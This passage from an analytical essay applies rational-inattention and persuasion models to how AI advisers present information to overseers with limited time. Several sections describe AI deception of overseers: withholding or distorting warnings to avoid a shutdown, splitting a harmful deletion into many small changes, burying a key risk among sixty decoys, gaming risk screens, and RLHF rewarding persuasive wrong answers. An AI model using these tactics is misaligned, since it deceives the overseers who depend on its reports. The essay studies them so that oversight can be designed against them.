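Advice can also make a person less sure and push her towards a safe option. In another of their examples, she can choose between two risky actions, one worth 6 and the other −12, or a safe action that is always worth 3. Without advice, she never takes the safe action. The AI sends one of two messages, and half the time she gets the one that leaves her with nearly even odds on which risky action is right. She then takes the safe action 91% of the time instead of investigating further, and her average decision quality falls from 5.36 to 4.42.

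Making advice easier to read can also make decisions worse. Suppose understanding the AI's message takes the doctor more effort per nat of information than running her own tests. She ignores the message and learns about the patient directly, so her decision quality stays at 0.364. If a redesign lets her understand the message without effort, she uses it and stops testing, and her decision quality falls to 0.300. When the message takes an intermediate amount of effort to understand, the outcome can be even worse. In a different three-state example, the person takes in only part of the advice, but that part is enough to discourage her from checking.

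Making advice easier to read can improve decisions, so these results aren't a reason to make it hard to read. In the treatment example where attention takes a lot of effort, a clear flag raised decision quality from 0 to 0.300. But faster reading alone doesn't show that a redesign improved decisions, as with the agent traces that people judged faster without catching more errors.

### Evidence that AI predictions displace effort

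The theory holds only if people do less of their own work when they have an AI's prediction, and there is evidence that they do. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), whose work on human-AI collaboration includes fact-checking, found that AI predictions can reduce human effort. Chen and colleagues cite this finding as related to their triage example.

However, putting in less effort doesn't necessarily make decisions worse. The overseer with plenty of time read only a little more than half as much once the AI checked for other copies, and her accuracy rose. A fact-checker who stops searching when a reliable AI has settled a claim loses nothing. Reducing effort does harm only if that effort would have revealed something the AI's prediction leaves out, as the doctor's tests did for low-risk patients.

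A different problem is correlation neglect, the mistake of treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they overlap. The theory assumes that people don't make this mistake. Chen and colleagues list research on radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) among work on it. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and is 80% sure that it is a tumour, and an AI also reports 80%. If the two judgements are independent and she started from even odds, she should now be 94% sure. If both rest entirely on the same shadow, she should still be 80% sure. A radiologist who wants to be 90% sure before making a diagnosis would make it too early if she treated the second case like the first.

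The radiologist would also spend less effort in this case, so an observer who recorded only her time could not tell her from the doctor who sensibly stopped testing. But unlike the doctor, who understands the AI perfectly, she has misunderstood the advice, and teaching her how the AI works might solve her problem.

AI advice can also displace what people already know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) considers people who have relevant knowledge that a language model lacks. Showing them the model's written reasoning increased their trust and led them to use less of their own knowledge, even though the reasoning included self-checks and signs of uncertainty that could have helped them notice when the model was wrong. This is harder to explain as a sensible way to save effort, because using existing knowledge should take much less attention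 than running a test. It may still take some attention if people have to work out how their knowledge bears on a long argument.

### Telling a sensible saving from misuse

A person who checks less because of AI advice may be making the best choice for herself, or she may be misjudging the advice, her own knowledge or the value of checking. Economists would call only the first case rational inattention.

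Overconfidence is a common source of such misjudgements. *When Confidence Limits Attention*, from the Berlin School of Economics, describes research by Ciril Bosch-Rosa, Muhammed Bulutay and Bernhard Kassner on overprecision, the tendency to overestimate the accuracy of one's beliefs. They find that people often ignore useful information because they are too sure of what they already believe, not only because it takes effort to process. An overprecise overseer could neglect the AI's advice, her own further checks, or both.

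Accurate advice can't reduce net value under the Shannon cost, so any loss of decision quality must come with a saving in effort worth at least as much. If people make worse decisions after getting accurate advice and put in as much effort as before, the Shannon model can't explain the result. Misuse is then a likely explanation, though net value can also fall under some other cost functions.

When effort does fall, researchers need data on more than final decisions. Chen and colleagues recommend that organisations also log follow-up tests, searches and reviews of records. Ideally, a hospital would show doctors the AI's flag for a random selection of patients, record which tests they ordered after each message, and find out the true condition of every patient, including untreated patients. It could also ask the doctors for their probability estimates before and after testing.

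| What researchers observe | Sensible saving | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities after the advice | Match how often each condition occurs | Too high or too low |
| Final decisions | The best available, given what the person learned | Often worse than another available choice |
| Response to higher stakes or easier checks | Checks more once it is worth the effort | May not change, or may change at the wrong point |

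The stated probabilities matter because doctors with different beliefs can behave identically. Suppose one doctor correctly believes that an unflagged patient has a one-in-three chance of being low-risk. Another takes the missing flag as a sign that the patient doesn't need treatment, and puts this chance at 10%. At λ = 1, neither doctor tests or treats any unflagged patients, so their records look the same.

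If the hospital doubled the value of correct decisions to the doctors, the doctor with the correct belief would start testing unflagged patients and end up treating about 23% of them. The other would still test none of them, because at these stakes she would order a test only if she believed the chance that a patient benefits from treatment was above 13.5%. The hospital could correct her mistake by telling her how often unflagged patients benefit. The same information would not change her colleague's behavior, which would require easier tests or a stronger reason to order them.

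## What an adviser can gain by choosing what to show

The AI that flagged severe cases for the doctor had no aims of its own. Other advisers may want a particular decision and choose a disclosure policy to bring it about, based on how they expect the overseer to divide her attention. Economists have studied advisers who want her to decide well and advisers who only want her to say yes.

### Persuasion when reading takes no effort

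The standard model is Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. An adviser commits in advance to a rule for what to show in each state. The overseer knows the rule and updates by Bayes' rule on the message she gets. In a later paper, Gentzkow and Kamenica describe the adviser as controlling what additional information people generate.

As in an earlier example, suppose that 10% of proposals are harmful and that the overseer gains 10 from rejecting a harmful one and 1 from approving a harmless one. With no information, she rejects everything and averages 1.0. An adviser wants her to approve proposals, so it labels all the harmless ones and 90% of the harmful ones "safe". One in eleven "safe" proposals is then harmful, which is the highest risk she will accept. She approves everything labelled "safe", which is 99% of proposals, and still averages 1.0,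 whereas honest labels would give her 1.9. She follows the labels even though she knows how the adviser assigns them, because she can't do better by ignoring them.

### Making the message worth reading

This policy fails if reading the label takes any effort. She gains nothing from reading it, so she would skip it and reject everything. To persuade her, the adviser must first give her a reason to read. *Persuading an Inattentive and Privately Informed Receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2025) studies this problem. In its model, the reader chooses how much effort to make, and more effort makes her more likely to take in the message, whatever it turns out to contain.

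In the example, the adviser has to make the label just valuable enough to repay the effort of reading it.

| Effort of reading each label | Harmful proposals labelled "safe" | Proposals approved | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 99% | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 85% | 98.5% | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 94% | 1.50 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 90% | 1.90 |
| More than 0.9 | Any policy | 0% | 1.00 |

Her decisions improve as reading gets harder, up to the point where no policy is worth reading. Her net value stays at 1.0 throughout because the adviser gives her only enough extra information to offset her effort.

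Dall'Ara's main results concern readers who differ in how much effort reading takes them and in how good a proposal must be before they approve it. The adviser can't see either difference. If readers' standards cluster around a single peak, one of the adviser's best policies is to describe the bad cases exactly and give all the good ones the same message. An adviser using a policy of this form also reveals more when reading takes a little effort than when it takes none.

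### When understanding the message takes effort

In Dall'Ara's model, a reader takes in a message completely or not at all. Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, let her read selectively and imperfectly, as in the Shannon model. If S is the state, X the adviser's message and M what she takes from it, her effort is proportional to

I(X;M) = I(S;M) + I(X;M|S)

The first term on the right is how much she learns about the state, and the second is the attention she spends on noise in the message. The equation holds because she learns about the state only through the message.

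For example, suppose an AI labels every harmless proposal "safe" and tosses a coin to decide whether to flag each harmful one. An overseer who reads every label correctly processes 0.286 bits per proposal, of which 0.186 are about harm and 0.1 are about the coin tosses. She can't avoid processing the information about the coin tosses, because it is mixed into the only message she gets. Separate padding, such as a page on formatting, takes no attention in this model because she can skip it without reading it first.

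Suppose now that the adviser wants her to make good decisions but doesn't bear the effort of her reading. Approving a proposal gains or loses 0.5, 2 or 6, with all six possibilities equally likely, and rejecting it is worth 0. At λ = 1 per nat, she decides correctly with probability

e^x / (1 + e^x)

where x is the average size of the gain or loss, given the message. The table compares three policies. Perfect decisions would be worth 1.417.

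| What the adviser shows | Mistakes when 0.5 is at stake | Mistakes when 2 is at stake | Mistakes when 6 is at stake | Decision quality | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact gain or loss | 37.8% | 11.9% | 0.2% | 1.269 | 0.925 |
| The exact figure for small cases, "clearly good" or "clearly bad" for the rest | 37.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.306 | 0.894 |
| Only "approve" or "reject" | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 1.259 | 0.781 |

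When the adviser gives exact figures, the decision-maker is almost never wrong about the largest cases but is careless with the medium ones. If the adviser gives the same message for both, she has to treat a medium case as if it might be a large one. She then makes slightly more mistakes on large cases and far fewer on medium ones. Using that message for small cases too goes too far, because they lower the average stakes behind each recommendation.

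Bloedel and Segal find that a well-meaning adviser's best policy has the same general form when the state can take any value on a scale. In *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, Bloedel summarises the policy as giving a definite recommendation in extreme cases, where the right action is clear, and full information in intermediate cases, where the reader can learn for herself.

Unlike the adviser, the overseer would choose the exact figures. Her net value is highest with them because they let her save effort on cases that matter less. This always holds in the model, since filtering the facts never makes it easier for her to learn what she wants to know. The adviser is being paternalistic, though an employer who depends on her decisions might approve.

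Caltech's *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2021), an abstract of a later version of the work, notes that the best disclosure tends to become more informative as attention takes more effort, though we might expect a tired reader to need simpler messages. If λ doubles in the example, showing the exact figures gives the best decisions, worth 1.070, compared with 1.026 for the mixed policy and 0.864 for a bare recommendation. With the higher λ, she makes mistakes on large cases too, so hiding which cases are large does more harm than good.

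The weakest part of this argument is how it treats short messages. In the example, the overseer gets 5.6% of one-word recommendations wrong. That error rate is hard to believe for a single word in large type, but easier to believe for a conclusion she skims in a long queue. If she could absorb a recommendation without effort, a well-meaning adviser that knew the right answer could state it, and she would always decide correctly.

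In the Shannon model, the wording of a message makes no difference as long as the information is the same. Bloedel notes that with other costs of attention, an adviser can gain by using simpler or more complex language, or even by changing a colour or font.

### An adviser that only wants a yes

Bloedel and Segal give the example of an online shop that recommends products and profits from every sale. Such an adviser has different goals from the customer and can gain by supplying more detail.

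Suppose that approving a proposal gains 3 in 40% of cases, loses 1 in 30% and loses 5 in the other 30%. An overseer who didn't read the proposals would reject them all, because approving one loses 0.6 on average.

| What the adviser shows | Approved if reading takes no effort | Approved at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" or "bad", truthfully | 40% | 39% |
| "Good", or the exact size of the harm | 40% | 45% |
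| "Acceptable" for good and mildly harmful proposals, "bad" for the rest | 70% | 59% |
| "Acceptable" for three-fifths of the severely harmful ones too | 88% | 0% |

The first two rows show how detail can distract. Both policies are completely honest, and a fully attentive overseer would make the same decisions under either. But an overseer with limited attention takes less care over harmful proposals when she can see that the harm is mild. She approves 23% of these, compared with 3% when every harmful proposal has the same label. With the added detail, decision quality falls slightly, from 1.058 to 1.053, while her net value rises from 0.576 to 0.626.

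The last row is the best policy for an adviser whose reader pays full attention. It gets no approvals from a reader who has to make an effort, because the message "acceptable" is of no use to her. For an adviser that only wants approvals, Dall'Ara describes Bloedel and Segal's best policy as sending a single message for the best states and describing the rest exactly. The single message can cover some harmful proposals as well as the good ones, and the exact descriptions of the others make the reader more likely to make mistakes.

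An adviser can therefore describe a proposal's drawbacks accurately and at length without being on the overseer's side. A company could test whether the detail distracts overseers by giving some of them the detailed report and others a truthful one-line verdict, then comparing how many harmful proposals each group approves.

### When a well-meaning adviser should show everything

A well-meaning adviser has no reason to withhold anything from an overseer with fixed capacity. She could learn anything from the full facts that she could learn from a filtered message, and it would take no more capacity because there would be no added noise to track. The full facts also give her more options for what to learn. Since she gains nothing by using less of her capacity, she wants the same thing as the adviser and will choose the option that is best for both.

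In the example with gains and losses of 0.5, 2 and 6, she absorbs 0.59 bits under the mixed policy. If her capacity were fixed at that amount, showing her the exact figures instead would raise decision quality from 1.306 to about 1.33. But when reading takes effort and she can choose how much to do, she responds to the exact figures partly by reading less.

Full disclosure is also best when there are only two states, such as a proposal being harmful or not. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) prove in *Attention Management* that full disclosure is best for every decision if and only if there is a single issue to learn about. The adviser then can't steer the decision-maker's attention to a more useful question, so withholding information only leaves her less informed.

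A company that wants to help its overseers therefore has to find out what limits their attention. The experiments with larger prizes mostly gave evidence against a fixed capacity for single decisions, but reviewers facing a growing pile of code behaved as if their total attention were fixed. The company should make all the facts available if overseers use the time they save to review the next proposal, but it might get better decisions by leaving some facts out if they finish early instead.

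Full disclosure in these models lets the overseer learn any part of the truth directly, so it doesn't have to mean a forty-page report.

### Withholding, downplaying and exaggerating

Bloedel and Segal's overseer makes an effort to understand a message. In *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020), the effort depends on how much a person learns about the state, which suits someone working through data. The adviser is a teacher who cares only about a student's exam results. The correct answer to each question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student can give any answer *a* between −1 and 1, and the score falls with the square of the distance from the correct answer.

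The student's effort is κ times the squared distance between the belief before and after learning. It is worth telling two neighbouring messages apart only if

|a′ − a| ≥ √κ ‖ν′ − ν‖

where a and a′ are the answers the student would give after each message, and ν and ν′ are the corresponding beliefs. The left side measures how much the distinction changes the answer, and the right side how hard it is to make.

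If the teacher reveals everything and κ is between 0.5 and 2, the student stops recognising uncertain questions as a separate category. If the three answers are also equally likely, the student sorts every question into "probably true" or "probably false" and answers two-thirds of the way to the corresponding end of the scale. The table applies the paper's formulas to this case.

| κ | The teacher's best policy | Average squared error if the teacher shows everything | Average squared error with the best policy |
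|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Show everything | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | Present 14% of true and false answers as uncertain | 0.222 | 0.090 |
| 1 | Present all uncertain answers as false | 0.222 | 0.167 |
| 1.75 | Present 83% of uncertain answers as false and the rest as true | 0.222 | 0.200 |
| Above 2 | Nothing helps | 0.667 | 0.667 |

At κ = 0.7, the teacher downplays by calling some clear answers uncertain. This makes "uncertain" less different from the other messages and so easier to learn, and the student now finds it worthwhile to distinguish all three messages. The student rarely makes mistakes, but every mistake is large. At higher values of κ, the teacher exaggerates by giving uncertain questions a definite answer, and the student makes smaller mistakes more often.

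The gains are large for intermediate values of κ, but the policies would be hard to defend. An AI that reported a known danger as "uncertain" 14% of the time would look dishonest to anyone who didn't know its policy and would be dangerous to anyone who took the word literally. The student benefits only by knowing that the AI sometimes says "uncertain" when it knows the answer is "true" or "false", and allowing for it.

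### Readers who can check for themselves

An overseer who doubts a label may be able to inspect the servers herself. Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, consider a reader who absorbs the adviser's message effortlessly and can then, with effort, investigate further. They prove that there is always an equilibrium in which she never investigates, because the adviser can supply in advance whatever she would have found.

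Her ability to check still limits the adviser. In the first example, the adviser labelled nine in ten harmful proposals "safe". When she can check, it must make that label reliable enough that she approves without checking.

| Price of her own checks (λ, per nat) | Harmful proposals labelled "safe" | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 1.90 |
| 5 | 26% | 1.64 |
| 20 | 68% | 1.22 |
| She can't check | 90% | 1.00 |

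An employer who saw that nobody used the inspection tools might remove them to save money. In the first row, the adviser could then mislabel nine in ten harmful proposals, up from about one in 3,900.

Easier checking never helps the adviser. It never hurts the reader when there are two states and two actions, but in richer problems it can leave both worse off. Matysková and Montes give an example in which the two agree on the direction of the right response but the reader reacts more strongly than the adviser would like. Suppose an AI wants to repair a fault quietly, while the overseer would shut down the whole service if she were sure that the fault was serious. The AI keeps its warning vague so that she won't shut the service down. If checking becomes easier, a clear warning could prompt her to find out the rest, so the AI makes its warning even vaguer. She doesn't check, and she knows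 less than she did when checking was harder.

### Deliberate overload

So far, we have assumed that the overseer can skip irrelevant pages without effort. In *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, Persson (2017) drops this assumption. In her model, a consumer has a fixed amount of attention to divide among a product's features and doesn't know in advance which of them matter. A seller can send cues that draw attention to particular features, and everything it discloses is true.

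If the law makes a seller reveal an unattractive feature, the seller can hide it among many irrelevant ones. Suppose a rule makes an AI list every known risk of a proposal, including a missing backup, and the overseer has time to look into three. If the list has three entries, she will look into the missing backup. But the AI could also obey the rule by listing sixty risks that look equally important. If she then picks three at random, she has a 5% chance of looking into the missing backup.

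A fixed capacity for attention doesn't protect her here, because the argument for full disclosure assumed that she could direct her attention to whatever mattered. Bloedel and Segal's adviser distracts with relevant detail, whereas the detail Persson's seller uses only looks relevant.

Persson argues that one natural remedy, requiring a clear format, can lead sellers to make the product itself more complicated, which she calls complexification. They break its value into so many parts that nothing a buyer has time to learn would change her decision. An AI agent might likewise split one harmful deletion into sixty small changes. An overseer who examines three and finds that each does only a little harm has no reason to stop the rest. No rule about reports would fix this, so the employer would have to regulate the proposed changes themselves, for example by requiring a single approval for their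 combined effect.

### Competing advisers

Another possible remedy is to let advisers compete. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) notes that, in earlier research, competition increased disclosure in some settings and reduced it in others. Limited attention can also increase or reduce disclosure.

In *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, Jain and Whitmeyer (2019) give a hopeful result about two sellers who each decide how much to reveal about their own product to a buyer choosing between them. Their example is a doctor choosing between two drugs. They cite an estimate that a doctor would need 600 hours to skim one month's research relevant to general practice.

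If attention takes enough effort, the doctor wants to learn about only one drug, then either prescribe it or choose the other without reading about it. If one company hides something, she can read about its rival instead and choose equally well, so the company gains nothing by hiding it. In one equilibrium, therefore, both companies let her learn as much as she wants. When attention takes little or no effort, full disclosure isn't an equilibrium.

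This result would apply most directly to an overseer who must choose one of two AI systems' proposals, when each system reports only on its own. The effect can reverse when many advisers compete to be heard. In Persson's model, as proposing an action becomes easier, a person first benefits from having more options. Then worse proposals arrive, finding a good one takes more reading, and eventually she stops screening and picks proposals to study at random. AI makes proposals very easy to write, so an employer may need to limit how many reach each overseer.

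In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (first appeared August 2026), Cao and Sun ask how a platform should divide space between two advocates who want opposite decisions. Each advocate has a collection of true findings and can withhold any of them. The reader averages what she sees without allowing for what is missing.

In their example, one-fifth of the findings have the value 9 and four-fifths have the value 4, so the true average is 5. If one advocate fills half the space with 9s and the other fills half with 4s, the reader concludes that the average is 6.5. The platform could instead reserve a slot for each finding and leave it empty if the advocate withholds that finding. The advocate for a high number then shows its 9s and leaves four-fifths of its slots empty, while its opponent shows its 4s and leaves one-fifth empty. The reader sees 20% 9s and 80% 4s and correctly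 concludes that the average is 5. Cao and Sun show that giving both advocates equal space in this way leads to the right answer whenever both collections are large and come from the same population.

Attention here means the prominence that the platform gives a finding, not the time or effort a reader spends on it. The scheme also depends on a fixed list of findings. An AI that could add findings to the list, or give an empty slot's space to a better argument, could bring the bias back. A company could try the idea by choosing a list of checks before two AI systems argue for and against a proposal, then showing a blank wherever either system declined to report a result.

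### What if the adviser can't commit?

Most of these models assume that the adviser commits to its policy before it knows the state. A human adviser usually can't make that commitment, because once she sees a particular case, she may want to depart from the rule she announced.

This temptation is strong even for an adviser that shares the overseer's goals. In the earlier example, the overseer makes a mistake in 38% of the cases she thinks are worth 0.5, but in only 0.2% of those she thinks are worth 6. A helpful adviser would like her to be careful every time, so it has a reason to describe every case as worth 6. The overseer comes to expect this and ignores the adviser's figures. Bloedel and Segal show that, without commitment, a well-meaning adviser can truthfully convey at most which action is better.

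In the example, decision quality falls to 1.259, below both the 1.306 of the mixed policy and the 1.269 the overseer would reach with reliable exact figures. She would therefore gain from evidence that the adviser can't alter, such as original server logs. An adviser that only wants approvals is in a worse position if nobody can verify what it tells her, because it will recommend approval every time and she has no reason to listen.

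Lyu and Suen (2022) study a middle case in which the adviser publicly commits to a test but sees the result privately and can misreport it. This is like a company publishing its test procedure and then letting an AI summarise the results. Giving overseers the raw results would remove this opportunity to misreport.

The reader also has to know the policy and respond to it as the theory predicts. Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024) designed a policy that gives people a recommendation and only partial information. In theory, it would improve a group's welfare even if people departed from perfect rationality in several well-known ways. In an online experiment with 2,600 people, it did no better than full information, even when individual and group interests coincided, because people didn't follow the recommendation often enough. The experiment was about balancing individual and group welfare, not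 limited attention, but it suggests that an adviser who withholds facts may not be able to rely on people to follow the advice.

### An AI model with millions of users

Commitment is a more reasonable assumption for an AI model than for a human adviser. A company trains a model once and gives everyone the same version until the next update, so the model's way of describing proposals is largely settled before any overseer opens a report. If the training rewards approvals, it can favour reports that distract readers, even if nobody at the company intended this and the model neither plans nor foresees it. Whether trained models behave this way is an empirical question.

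However, a capable model can adapt to the situation and might report differently when it has evidence that nobody will check. The company can also change the model's behaviour overnight with an update. A reporting rule that holds on average across millions of conversations may therefore not hold in the one the overseer cares about.

The assumption that she knows the policy is less reasonable. If one in eleven proposals labelled "safe" were harmful, and she learned how each one turned out, she would have a 94% chance of seeing at least one harmful case among her first 30 approvals. But she often won't learn the outcomes. No individual could detect subtler policies, such as the one that mislabels one harmful proposal in 3,900. A company that pools the records of many overseers could detect them and publish how often each label is wrong.

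Dall'Ara proves that an adviser with many different readers gains nothing by offering a menu of policies and letting each reader choose by describing herself, because a single policy would lead each reader to the same effort and decision as the menu. This result applies to an adviser that can't observe its readers, but an AI assistant that has worked with an overseer for months has a record of which warnings she opened, how long she took, and what she approved late in the day. It could use the record to put the most important evidence where she is likely to read it or likely to miss it. Her employer could limit the second use by keeping the record from the model that writes the reports, but the model would then also lose a way to help her.

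## Designing AI output for a reader with little time

An AI's output makes good use of an overseer's attention if she makes better decisions in her five minutes than she would with a different presentation of the same facts. A shorter report or faster reading doesn't prove this, because people can save time without catching more errors, as with Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface, or even make worse decisions. A fair test has to measure decisions and include cases where the AI is wrong.

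### Training on hurried approval

Developers usually train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two responses to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to give responses like the ones they chose. RLHF therefore rewards whatever raters approve of in the time they spend on the comparison. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reviews research showing that raters favour longer responses, lists, bold text and links, and that length accounts for much of the measured gain from RLHF.

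*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) finds that, to a first approximation, training makes a model agree more with its users if responses that agree get a higher average reward than responses that don't. The same reasoning applies to persuasive errors. Suppose a model gives right answers with plain arguments 70% of the time and wrong answers with persuasive arguments 30% of the time, and hurried raters approve 60% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. If training multiplies the odds of each kind of answer by e^{10 × approval rate}, right answers fall to 46% while average approval rises from 63% to 65%. If the raters had time to check, and approved 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the same training would make over 99.9% of answers right.

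*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen and colleagues, reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make wrong output more convincing to people without making it more correct. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the experiments, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. In one task, a model had to answer a question about a story and argue for its answer. The software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model, which graded the answers in place of a person, wasn't given the story. When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and gave the full story to both the model and the grader, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, the newer model learned little,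 but it didn't become less accurate as its reward rose.

The critics repeated only one of the original settings and none of the tests on people, and they still consider the risk plausible. In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers say they deliberately withheld the story from one grader because people with limited time can't check every answer against a long article. The overseer with forty pages has much the same problem. Whether a software fault or a deadline keeps graders from seeing the source, they can reward an answer only for how well it is argued.

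Other work suggests that the grader's information matters. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF made models more indifferent to the truth, and that it increased deception most when the model lacked the relevant fact. *RLHS* (2025) compared training on immediate feedback with training on feedback given after a simulation of what happened next. The later feedback produced advice that served users better but left them less satisfied.

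But preference training doesn't always make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), training on examples of persuasive text increased a model's effect on people's attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations, but a further stage of preference training didn't increase it any more. The researchers hadn't preregistered the study.

Developers can also test whether a model is trying to please its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes training a model to believe that its grader wants one thing and its users want another, then observing which it does. The two beliefs have to differ because otherwise a model that does what its grader wants may be doing so because it thinks its users want the same thing.

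### Sets of possible answers

An AI that is unsure can give the overseer a set of possible answers instead of a single answer. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

Suppose a company has records of 99 past server failures and their causes. It scores each failure as one minus the probability that the AI gave to the true cause. It then ranks the scores from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as a threshold. If a new failure resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.88, the set includes every cause the AI gives a probability of at least 12%. In the earlier example with five possible causes, the overseer would see the top three.

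Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, use rational inattention to explain the benefit of a prediction set, which narrows the possibilities before the person spends any effort. Choosing among 1,000 equally likely labels involves about 10 bits of uncertainty. A set of four labels with a 10% chance of missing the right one reduces this to about 3.3 bits.

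Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested such sets in a randomised trial. In the main experiment, 450 people classified photographs, the emotions in online comments, or names in sentences. Some saw conformal sets, some saw the AI's top three answers, and others had no help. In all three tasks, people answered more accurately with conformal sets than with top-three sets, although both kinds contained the right answer about equally often.

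In the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets, which averaged 2.49 answers, and 55.4% of the time with sets of three answers. When Cresswell and colleagues enlarged the conformal sets to an average of 2.77 answers, accuracy fell to 56.9%. People gained most when the set contained a single answer, so much of the benefit came from cases where the AI was in effect making a recommendation. The sets didn't consistently save time. The AI alone was right 67.2% of the time in the emotion task, more often than people using its sets.

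*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) found that prediction sets gave no advantage on easy images and some advantage on unfamiliar ones, especially when the sets were small.

The guarantee can be worthless for approve-or-reject decisions. If 10% of proposals are harmful, an AI that labels every proposal "harmless" is right 90% of the time and satisfies a 90% guarantee. A company could require 90% coverage for harmful and harmless proposals separately, but this can also fail when conditions change. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* set a separate 90% target for each type of skin lesion. Overall coverage was 90.4% on images from the original source but 84.2% on images from another. The share of cases with a single answer fell from 51%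 to 26%.

The best size for a set of answers also depends on how the overseer uses it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert who recognises the right answer whenever it is in the set, and a guesser who picks from the set at random. A four-answer set with 95% coverage would make the expert right 95% of the time and the guesser 24%. A two-answer set with 85% coverage would lower the expert's accuracy to 85% and raise the guesser's to 43%.

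When an AI offered a set of possible answers, some of the participants whom Hullman and colleagues describe decided first and then checked whether their answer was in the set, while others looked only at the answers it contained. If a system forces people to choose from the set, some who would have been right on their own will be wrong. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) finds a trade-off between avoiding this harm and improving overall accuracy.

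### How many options to show

When several options would do, the overseer wants the best one, and a longer list is more likely to contain it. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, model a shopper and an AI that shares her aims. She can describe what she wants in more detail or look through more recommendations. Together they maximise

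value of the chosen product − λ_c × information in her message − λ_s × ln n

where n is the number of recommendations, and λ_c and λ_s are the prices of describing and searching. The term ln n is the entropy, in nats, of a choice among n equally likely options.

If the AI draws recommendations at random from its beliefs about what the user wants, the best number of recommendations grows as e^{αd}, where d is the number of features that matter and α depends on how much effort it takes her to describe what she wants and to search the list. Dong and colleagues give an example with 15 features, α = 0.15 and 15 recommendations, although e^{αd} alone is about 9.5. For some levels of effort, it is best to combine a partial description with a list. If the AI can also give her message extra weight when it picks products, and there are many features, it is best to rely entirely on either describing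 or searching, whichever takes less effort.

Under the logarithmic formula, long lists seem to take little effort to search. Suppose the AI proposes n repairs whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the overseer always finds the best. The table compares a search effort of 0.1 × ln n with one that rises by 0.069 for each repair after the first.

| Repairs shown | Average quality of the best | Net value, logarithmic cost | Net value, equal cost per repair |
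|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.67 | −0.03 |

The two costs are equal for a list of two repairs, but the best list has eight repairs under the logarithmic cost and three under the other. If an overseer has to read a page about each repair, her cost is closer to the one in the last column, so she would probably want a shorter list than the model recommends.

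Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, ran an experiment to find how much choice to give people. In a game, 1,600 people fought a wildfire by choosing which burning square to put out next. An AI scored the squares, and players could choose only those within a set margin of the highest score. With the best margin, about a tenth of the range of scores, players did about 30% better than people playing alone and 2.3% better than the AI alone.

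This is the clearest example here of a design that does better than either the person or the AI alone. But the evidence comes from only one simple game, and players couldn't overrule the AI when it excluded the right square. Someone overseeing an AI needs a way to reject every option it lists.

### Cheap screening before careful checks

An overseer who can't check everything might have a program score every item and then check only the ones with the highest scores. Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, derives a limit on how much this can help. Suppose the program screens K items and the overseer checks B of them. A share p of the items would tell her something useful, and J is the mutual information, in bits, between an item's score and whether it is useful. The share of her checks that tell her something is at most about

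p + 0.59 √(JK/B)

Even a poor screen can help if it covers many items. Suppose 5% of an agent's actions are worth checking, the overseer can check 100, and J is only 0.001 bits. The last column shows how many useful checks she can expect if the scores follow a normal distribution.

| Actions screened | Most useful checks possible | Useful checks with normal scores |
|---|---|---|
| None (random checks) | 5 | 5 |
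| 1,000 | 11 | 6.4 |
| 4,000 | 17 | 6.9 |

You shows that when an overseer can check only a small fraction of actions, screening more of them helps a lot only if a few have exceptionally high scores. Otherwise the gain grows only logarithmically. Screening four times as many actions doubles the largest possible gain over checking at random, but if the scores are normally distributed, the overseer finds hardly anything more.

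The theory also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the screen. If an AI learns which descriptions get low risk scores, it could make harmful actions look safer than ordinary ones, and the overseer would then do better by checking at random. She could guard against this by choosing some checks at random and comparing how often the random and targeted checks find harm.

### Evidence in place of explanations and scores

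*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that language models' arguments both for and against an answer changed how plausible people thought the answer was. An adviser that chooses which arguments to show can therefore influence a decision without giving the overseer any facts to check.

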